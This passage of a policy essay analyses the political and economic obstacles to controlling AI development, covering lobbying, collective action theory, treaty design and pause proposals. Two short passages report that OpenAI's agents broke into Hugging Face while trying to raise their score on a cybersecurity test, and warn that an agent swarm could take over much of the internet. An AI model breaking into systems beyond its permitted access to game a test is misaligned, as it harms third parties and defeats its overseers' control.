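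The historian Thomas Hughes used the term technological momentum for the way a technology becomes harder to control as it grows. A young system such as an electricity grid is open to social choices, but as it grows it acquires equipment, specialists and organisations whose future depends on it. One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical industry, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia at very high pressures. Afterwards it used its high-pressure plant and engineers to make petrol from coal. When cheap oil made the project unprofitable, the company running it carried on, and in 1933 it reached an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for the fuel.

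However, momentum can fail. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, although rising costs had already reduced orders. Spending on data centres has given AI a great deal of momentum, but companies still need land, electricity and often a local permit to build them. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

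A related idea is the pacing problem, the tendency of law to move more slowly than technology. It is different from pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI. Carvão and colleagues cite research which found that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Law can lag in this way even when nobody opposes a rule. A bill that takes two years to pass and 18 months to come into force will govern products that its drafters never saw. This is ordinary delay, and a legislature can shorten it by writing broad duties and leaving the details to an agency. But delay gives an industry time to grow, so a legislature that meant to act may face opposition that would not have existed three years earlier.

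### AI money in the 2026 elections

Olson's theory predicts that AI companies will outspend the public, and they do spend heavily on lobbying. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at some point in 2025. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from that work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, which was 61% more than a year earlier according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

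These totals show little about what the lobbyists asked for. Software and services companies employed only 30% of the AI lobbyists that Public Citizen counted, and the rest worked for industries such as health care, finance and defence. The developers also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and AI safety standards were among the subjects it lobbied on, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

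Ahead of the midterms, AI companies, executives and investors funded political groups on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. They gave over $180 million to these industry-linked groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for secure AI and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

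Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to report its donors publicly, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections, but that its chief executive, Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. By late June, groups that favoured regulation had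 spent more than their opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to figures Fortune (2026) took from the publication Transformer.

Both networks had impressive records. At one stage in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, according to CNBC. But a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

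The competitive races are more informative, and there were few of them. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The results went in several directions:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores and about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
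| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

The figures in the first two rows come from Stan, and the rest come from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Estimates vary somewhat. White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, and Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million.

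Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and his primary was the closest thing to a direct test. The side that favoured regulation spent almost twice as much and lost. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was another advocate of regulation who had campaigned on AI safety.

Opponents of regulation fared badly in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". A public revolt against AI may be only part of the reason. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. But most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than the source of the money. Rich donors with other causes also did poorly. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires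 Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, according to *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026).

The election results are therefore evidence against the idea that AI companies can buy the legislature they want. They are weaker evidence on whether money blocks controls, because spending can influence legislators without winning a seat. White attributes much of the crypto industry's influence to legislators' fear of its spending. If a member of Congress quietly drops an AI bill to avoid an $8 million campaign, the election results will not reflect it. That fear has probably weakened since November, but lobbying continues and the serious AI bills remain stalled. The election may even have made a federal law harder to pass, since from January a Democratic Congress will need the consent of a Republican president. On Tsebelis's account, this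 matters only if the two sides differ over AI, and so far politicians disagree about it within both parties as well as between them.

The money spent in favour of regulation is harder to fit into Olson's theory. In the invented example, five firms with identical costs would all oppose the rule, but Anthropic has paid to promote rules that would bind it. If its leaders fear a disaster or want to slow down together with their rivals, they are doing some of the organising that the public can't do for itself. Stigler would suspect that they want rules smaller competitors can't afford. The spending fits both explanations, so a better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would cost it more than they cost its competitors.

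### How the public sometimes wins

If Olson's logic held without exception, there would be few laws on clean air, food safety or car safety. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many:

| | Benefits for a few | Benefits for many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs for a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
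| **Costs for many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A dispute between unions and employers is interest-group politics, because both sides have a lot at stake and organise. Old-age pensions are majoritarian politics, because nearly everyone pays for them and expects to benefit. In client politics, the kind Stigler described, a small group gains a subsidy or a protected market at the expense of a public that barely notices. Most safety rules, including the hypothetical one with five firms, fall under entrepreneurial politics.

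Such rules pass when somebody, whom Wilson called a policy entrepreneur, organises on the public's behalf. This may be a senator who wants a national reputation, or a campaigner or journalist with a strong conviction. The entrepreneur uses a scandal or crisis to get attention and put the industry on the defensive. Citizens only have to care enough that politicians expect to gain votes by acting. They can do this without giving money or joining anything, and those who are going to vote anyway can take the issue into account with almost no extra effort.

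The standard example is car safety. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, when nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The campaign for safer cars had almost no money and faced one of the most powerful industries in the country, but by September Congress had passed a law that allowed the government to set safety standards for cars.

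Wilson's account only partly answers Olson, because it explains how a diffuse public can win but doesn't allow us to predict when. Nader's success depended partly on a blunder by General Motors. Public attention also tends to fade once a law has passed, while the industry keeps dealing with the regulator every week and may capture it again. An entrepreneur needs a harm that people can see, and cars had been killing people for more than sixty years before Congress acted. Entrepreneurial politics may therefore overcome the industry's advantage in organisation but still arrive too late to escape Collingridge's dilemma.

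The votes on data centres fit this pattern only in part. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. Those harms affect particular neighbourhoods, whose residents can see the building site and find one another at a public meeting. Their opposition is closer to interest-group politics than to Nader's campaign. The risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI falls on everyone and is not tied to a particular place, so a town's success in stopping a data centre is weak evidence that the public could win binding limits on the AI that companies develop.

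## The argument that an impasse can be broken

Rivalry abroad and lobbying at home both give people in power reasons not to adopt controls. People who hold the contingent view accept that these reasons are real but think they can change. The prisoners in the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma can't cooperate because the police keep them in separate cells, but most rivals can talk, agree on penalties, inspect each other or pay each other. Any of these can change how much they gain from restraint. On this view, the incentives behind an impasse come partly from arrangements that people made and can change.

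### Villages that govern their own water

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains by adding another animal, and the herders keep adding them until the grass is gone. Many scholars concluded that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government steps in. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying what such people did.

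People who shared a resource had often governed its use well themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send to the summer pasture only as many cows as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and picked out those with enough detail to compare. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems. In Nepal, farmer-run systems grew more rice and distributed water more fairly. But some groups failed, and 11 of 44 fishing groups had not organised at all.

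Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people chose how many tokens to invest in a shared resource that became less rewarding as they used it more. The group would have earned most by investing 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64, and players who couldn't communicate invested even more. When players could talk between rounds, they earned substantially more, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum. In groups whose members could fine each other but couldn't talk, players used fines so often that the cost offset much of the gain.

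Ostrom hoped to find specific rules that worked everywhere, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She settled for eight general features that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. About two-thirds of the more than 100 studies in a later review supported the principles.

| Design principle | How well it suits a few rival AI companies or states |
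|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly: the leaders are easy to list, but newcomers can copy or steal models |
| Rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more pay more | Poorly: the leader gives up the most and may not gain the most |
| Most of those affected can help to change the rules | Well for the rivals themselves, less so for the public |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Only if rivals can inspect each other without learning secrets |
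| Penalties start low and rise with repeated violations | Well for small breaches, badly for one that decides the race |
| Disputes have a quick, cheap forum | Well: a hotline or joint commission could do this |
| The government lets users make their own rules | Companies may need an exemption from antitrust law, but states need nobody's permission |
| Larger systems have several layers of rules | Partly: national law can sit above company rules, but nothing sits above states |

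Penalties are the biggest difficulty. The groups in Ostrom's cases began with a small fine, so a mistake didn't destroy the agreement. None threatened to abandon restraint for ever after one violation, as players do in Dasdan's model of repeated play. A small fine is enough when a farmer gains only a little extra water by taking it out of turn. But if a secret breach could give one state a decisive advantage, a mild first penalty would come too late.

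The size of the prize also matters. One study of 152 forests found that they were more likely to regenerate where they had little commercial value, whereas AI has a great deal. The finding about talk is more encouraging, since the heads of a few AI laboratories or governments can meet in one room. But players in experiments have only small sums at stake, and it is unclear how far conversation alone would restrain people who expect to win or lose a war.

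### Treaties without an enforcer

States have no court or police force above them. No state can be made to sign a treaty, and one that has signed can usually withdraw after giving notice, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett defined a self-enforcing treaty as one in which no country would gain by joining or leaving, no outsider would gain by behaving differently, and the members do not want to rewrite their obligations.

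Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argued that a treaty strong enough to get countries to join can also get them to comply. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so if the other members have a credible punishment for staying out, they can punish smaller violations too. This reasoning assumes that they can detect the violation. A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would benefit from its rivals' restraint without being punished.

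Threats to punish cheating are hard to believe because punishing usually hurts the countries that do it. A stronger temptation to cheat calls for a harsher punishment, which does more harm to the countries imposing it. For this reason, Barrett found that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. The number of countries also matters. Two countries can keep each other honest by threatening to stop cooperating. With three or more, the members may prefer to strike a new deal after one of them cheats, and a country that expects this has less to fear. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett found that three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 can be few enough on others. An agreement between the United States and China would have only two parties, which helps as long as no third state is close behind them.

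Members can also pay a reluctant country to join, but Barrett found that such payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. They tend to shift the problem from getting some countries to hold back to getting others to pay. In AI, the obvious thing to offer is access to chips, but if the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese limits on training, it would be supplying the equipment needed to break those limits.

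Trade measures work better when the countries imposing them lose little by doing so. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the steel tariffs the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, timed for the year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

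The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, carried no such threat. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could avoid this by demanding a looser target or by missing the next target as well. Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target in 2005.

A threat to restrict trade helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, but such threats may not work for every treaty. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude that linking trade to a shared problem produces, at best, a coordination game, in which a country wants to join only if enough others do.

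### A treaty that waits for enough members

A minimum-participation clause addresses countries' fear of acting first, because the treaty binds nobody until a set number of countries have ratified it. Almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), although researchers know little about how much it helps.

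An invented example shows how an impasse could be broken. Five identical countries are deciding whether to hold back on a dangerous technology. Holding back costs a country $5 billion and gives every country, including itself, $2 billion worth of safety.

| Countries holding back | Each of them gets | Each other country gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | −$3 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | −$1 billion | $4 billion |
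| 3 | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| 4 | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| 5 | $5 billion | – |

Without a treaty, no country holds back. Even if all five were holding back, any one of them could raise its own payoff from $5 billion to $8 billion by stopping.

Suppose that a treaty takes effect only if at least three countries join, and lapses if membership falls below three. If three join, each gets $1 billion. A member that left would end the treaty and get nothing, so all three stay. The two outsiders get $6 billion each. If one of them joined while the other stayed out, it would get only $3 billion, so both stay out. The three-country minimum produces some restraint, but the five countries together gain $15 billion instead of the $25 billion they could have had.

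Setting the minimum at five would give each country more reason to join if the countries were sure to keep to it, since a country would get $5 billion by joining and nothing by refusing. But if four have ratified and the fifth refuses, the four could drop the clause, go ahead and still gain $3 billion each. The fifth would then get $8 billion, so it may refuse in the hope that the others will drop the clause.

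Rivalry changes this calculation. Suppose an outsider's lead would cost each member a further $4 billion. Four members would now lose $1 billion each by going ahead without the fifth, so the fifth can believe them when they say they won't. In a race for a decisive advantage, a treaty that leaves out a serious rival is therefore useless, but members can more credibly refuse to go ahead unless every serious rival joins.

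The clause removes the risk of being the only country to sign, but not the risk of being the only one to comply, because a member can ratify and then cheat in secret. It also gives bargaining power to countries that have not yet ratified. Kyoto needed a substantial number of ratifications to take effect, and Barrett judged that this requirement had done little to change behaviour. After the United States stayed out, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land as their condition for ratifying, so participation rose but the treaty achieved less.

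A large shared danger can also partly replace enforcement. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, ten groups of six students played a game in which each player had €40 and could pay into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything. The players couldn't talk to each other, and half the groups fell short.

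Barrett calculated the effect a treaty would have had. Each of the six members would pay €20 and keep €20. If one left, the other five would pay only €84 in total. The member who left could either pay the missing €36 or risk losing everything, and could expect to end up with €4 either way, so nobody would leave.

This works because everyone knows that the threshold is €120. When Barrett made the threshold uncertain, coordination normally collapsed, because paying a little less raised the risk only slightly and each country was tempted to let the others pay. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. This is discouraging for AI, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

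### Grace's case against assuming a race

A negotiator who is sure that the other side will race has no reason to try to break the impasse. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that people had accepted this belief with too little thought. She noticed that many people who feared extinction were willing to spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing down as too ambitious.

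Grace pointed out that societies often hold back from valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Competing countries have all largely avoided human cloning without a treaty between them. Sometimes people need only good information to coordinate. Hardly anyone eats sand, because people know it would do them no good, and building an AI system would do its builders no good if it were likely enough to kill them.

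These examples are good evidence that commercial pressure is weaker than people think. They are less useful as evidence about military pressure, because no country expected to lose a war for lack of a strep vaccine.

Grace also tested the idea of a race with a simple game. A player who builds AI loses 1 unit, and a player who builds it alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster, in which both players lose 10 and neither takes anything from the other. If the other player holds back, building has an expected payoff of −1, so it is better to hold back too and get 0. If the other player builds, the expected payoff is −10 for holding back and −6 for building, so it is better to build. This makes the game a trust dilemma, which is also how Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence.

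With these payoffs, the game is a trust dilemma if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 90% neither player would build under any circumstances. But Grace made up the payoffs, and extinction is surely much worse than losing to a rival. If a disaster cost 100 units instead of 10, the game would become a trust dilemma at about 8%. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, so with the higher cost the game could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

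In a trust dilemma, the belief that a race is unstoppable can be self-fulfilling, because a government that races out of fear gives its rival a reason to do the same. Grace thinks people adopt this belief easily, because the idea of a race is "much stickier than alternatives" even when the incentives don't support it. If only fear of China keeps Washington from accepting limits, Beijing could propose a mutual slowdown and expect Washington to be receptive.

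The belief that a rival will race could also be correct. A rival that prefers winning to joint restraint will not stop because the other side has become more trusting. Grace accepts that holding back in the hope of reaching a better equilibrium may make no sense against an opponent who is certain to race. In one of her models, putting all effort into safety was still the best choice against such an opponent, but she assumed that half the benefit of that work would reach the opponent.

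### Pause first, then negotiate

By late 2026, slowing AI development was no longer a fringe idea. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) set out the position of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group held that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and signal to China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. In that case, it should go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

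The argument depends on how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Domestic measures would gain much less time. The group's median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. It expects Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next training run to gain only days. Amodei, by contrast, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

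A pause could persuade China where a speech would not, because a government determined to win above all else would be unlikely to give up months of its lead. The threat to resume is believable because, in both the trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a rival that races is to race. The plan might work if China prefers joint restraint to winning and races out of fear. But if China would rather win, it could praise the pause and use the time to catch up.

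The difficult part would be deciding when the talks had failed. A rival that meant to race would have good reason to keep negotiating, and Washington could struggle to distinguish stalling from slow progress toward an agreement.

### Where the trust would come from

Critics can object that all these tools need enforcement or trust, and that the impasse arose because these were missing. A government can't punish a rival for continuing if it can't tell whether the rival has stopped training, and a rival that doesn't trust the government won't believe its offer of payment.

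*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that each promise to cut their emissions further for every cut the other makes, which gives both a reason to do more. But if both are free to break their promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and that reason disappears.

Experiments give the critics some support. *Learning from regulatory failure* reports one in which 96% of groups sharing a resource agreed on a plan to conserve it, but only about a third set up any way of enforcing the plan. The groups with enforcement cooperated better. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a system of pledges followed by review, much like the one in the Paris climate agreement. Review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more.

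The best reply is that rivals can start without full trust. They can agree to a limit so modest that betrayal would do little damage, learn whether the other side keeps to it, and develop ways to check compliance as they go. A model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* supports a similar order, with rewards alone while cooperation is rare and punishment once it is common. According to the paper, climate negotiators probably could not follow this advice, because states rarely agree to punishment.

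States may fear enforcement less than that suggests. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on how many countries ratified. This evidence is only modest, because negotiators probably include such provisions where they already expect countries to accept them.

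Small steps also take time. The Kyoto Protocol's first period of binding targets began eleven years after countries negotiated the treaty, and AI developers may not give governments that long to act.

The best test of the reply is the history of agreements that started small. If members went on to accept limits that required real sacrifices, and stayed when those limits began to hurt, small steps can build trust. If they only raised their pledges, or left as soon as compliance became burdensome, the critics are right. In AI, the most informative evidence would be a rival's response to an act of restraint that involved a real sacrifice. A Chinese statement welcoming an American pause would be weak evidence, but a decision to let inspectors into a data centre previously closed to them would be much stronger.

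## The argument that there is no impasse, or that restraint would be a mistake

Some people argue that there is no impasse, because governments have either left AI mostly uncontrolled for good reasons or already control it more than people realise. This argument has four versions, whose supporters often disagree with one another.

### The case for staying ahead

The Trump administration holds that the benefits of developing AI quickly and leading the world in it outweigh the risks. Basu sums up its doctrine as "build faster, regulate less, beat China". Trump revoked the previous administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

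The lead that Trump wants to protect is small. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text models and cost about 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A rule that delayed American companies by a year could therefore erase the whole lead.

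Delaying AI would also postpone its benefits, whatever China does. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. In a hypothetical case where AI brings equal benefits every year for 50 years unless a disaster prevents them all, a one-year delay loses 2% of the benefits. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Trump calls the danger "a hoax". If he is right, delay would not reduce any risk, and there is no impasse to explain.

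The best objection is that the administration mostly compares racing with a unilateral slowdown. If both countries slowed at the same rate, the United States would keep its lead. David Sacks replies that China "will not adopt the same constraints", as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. But a government that refuses a limit only because China won't accept one is at an impasse. To show that there is no impasse, defenders have to argue that the danger is small or that even a joint delay would do more harm than good.

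In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This made it harder to argue that the danger is small, though people who hold that view can reply that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, as Amodei accepts. Even so, people who want fast progress may have reason to want precautions. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) summarizes the argument as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could delay the industry longer than the tests that would have prevented it.

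### "Slow yourselves down"

Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, supported Anthropic and OpenAI slowing down but opposed what they wanted from the government. He told them in September that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he rejected an antitrust exemption, "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. He argues that companies already have a selfish reason to be careful, because they face lawsuits if their AI enables a damaging cyberattack.

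Companies can slow down on their own to some extent, which counts against the claim that competition makes all voluntary restraint impossible. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

But a company slowing down on its own does not solve a collective action problem. On Alexander's lake, the only fish farmer to install a filter would be poorer, and the water would be almost as dirty as before. A company that slows down takes the full loss itself, while its rivals go on creating most of the danger. In the model that Lifland describes, Anthropic's delay gains a median of only two to three days, partly because the company's own research continues in the meantime.

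In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's reluctance to go first doesn't show that it is insincere, and if it means what it said, it is at an impasse.

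Sacks might answer that he told the companies to agree with one another, and that the industry is now a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, which should make agreement easier. However, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and he opposes the exemption that would make such an agreement clearly legal. He also described the industry differently in August 2025, when he argued that fears of a runaway superintelligence were mistaken because five American companies kept "leapfrogging each other", according to Fortune (2025). If they still do, a company that stops will soon fall behind. An agreement between two American companies also would not bind Moonshot.

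Liability also deters too little when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would therefore turn down a $20 billion precaution that removed the danger. A legal duty to carry insurance could narrow the gap, but that would itself be a binding control. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

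Defenders of liability can say that it does not require a regulator to predict which harms will occur, which is a real advantage for ordinary harms. The European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December, so a victim need not prove the maker was at fault. But the EU adopted that rule alongside its AI Act, not as a substitute for it.

Sacks told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Amodei and members of both parties in Congress also want something like this, but it is still not federal law. Disagreement over the principle therefore does little to explain why this particular control is missing, though ordinary delay could explain a gap of three months.

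### The charge that rules protect the leaders

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to win rules that it can afford to follow but start-ups can't. He made the charge while still in the White House, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* recounts. He says a new regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He argues that while models waited for approval, the established companies would keep their customers and China would catch up.

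Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His version of this suspicion conflicts with Sacks's, because a rule that would bankrupt Anthropic cannot also be a scheme to entrench it.

Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. A start-up below such a threshold would not have to comply, which counts against the simplest form of the charge. Amodei also attributes the industry's concentration mainly to the enormous amount of computing that advanced models need, with or without regulation.

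The exemptions don't help a challenger that has just crossed the threshold, or one that publishes its model's weights. Anyone can run and alter an open model, so a duty to prevent misuse is much harder for its developer to meet than for Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. Amodei says the rules should leave room for open models, but nobody has settled the details that determine whether they do, and the charge is most plausible here.

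Kahn notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Large chains probably find compliance easier, but diners are better off with food safety rules. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training an advanced model. Still, it shows that a rule can favour big companies and be worth having. A company's selfish reason for supporting a rule is grounds for reading the text carefully, but the public may still benefit from the rule.

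Industry also uses its influence to block rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that technology billionaires persuaded Trump in May 2026 to back away from an executive order on AI. Suspicion of the industry is therefore a reason to distrust the absence of rules as well as proposed rules.

### Governments that bred the horse

A third group doubts the common view that technology moves too fast for lawmakers to control. In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm attack this view, which the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the law-lag narrative. They compare AI to a horse that governments bred and trained, and now pretend has bolted.

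On one account, there was no impasse, because governments chose weak controls on AI as a policy. From at least 2017, Canada, France and other countries adopted strategies to spread AI through their economies. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Governments also set up ethics bodies, often with the industry's help, and at least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group had ties to big technology companies. The EU's draft AI Act was meant partly to encourage businesses to develop AI, and it originally left out general-purpose systems.

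A more recent case shows that a government can also restrain AI quickly. In June 2026 the White House blocked two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their safeguards. Garekar notes that the White House had to use export-control law because no law specifically covered AI safety.

These facts refute the claim that governments are powerless, but they are much weaker evidence that there is no impasse. Promoting an industry is politically easier than restraining it, because companies welcome grants and oppose limits. A government whose economic plans depend on AI also has more to lose from slowing it down, so the history that Doezema and Frahm describe may help to explain an impasse.

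They would probably accept much of this, since they do not defend inaction. They want a public debate about whether AI is desirable at all, including how the law might counter it. They would reply that voters can hold politicians responsible for AI only if it is seen as a choice rather than as something out of control.

### Institutions with time to adapt

The last version of the argument is that AI changes society slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in the sense that people and organisations have to learn to use them. Adoption takes especially long where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Many harms arise only once a hospital or bank relies on a system, which gives regulators time to act.

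Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the central claim but expect capabilities to go on improving quickly. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators changed them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore criticise both people who put all their effort into slowing AI and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They want serious institutional reform and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time but reject the idea that safety depends mainly on controlling the pace of AI.

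Some harms can occur before organisations adopt a technology. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent that. Slow institutions also take longer to write rules, so their slowness delays the response to harms as well as some of the harms themselves.

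Kapoor and colleagues reasonably reply that resilience works no matter who builds the dangerous system. Better-secured software helps protect a hospital from a criminal using a Chinese open model, while an American limit on the pace of AI would not. But a hospital that takes ten years to adopt a useful new system may take just as long to replace a vulnerable old one, so resilience will come too late in some places unless someone requires it or pays for it.

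### What waiting is worth

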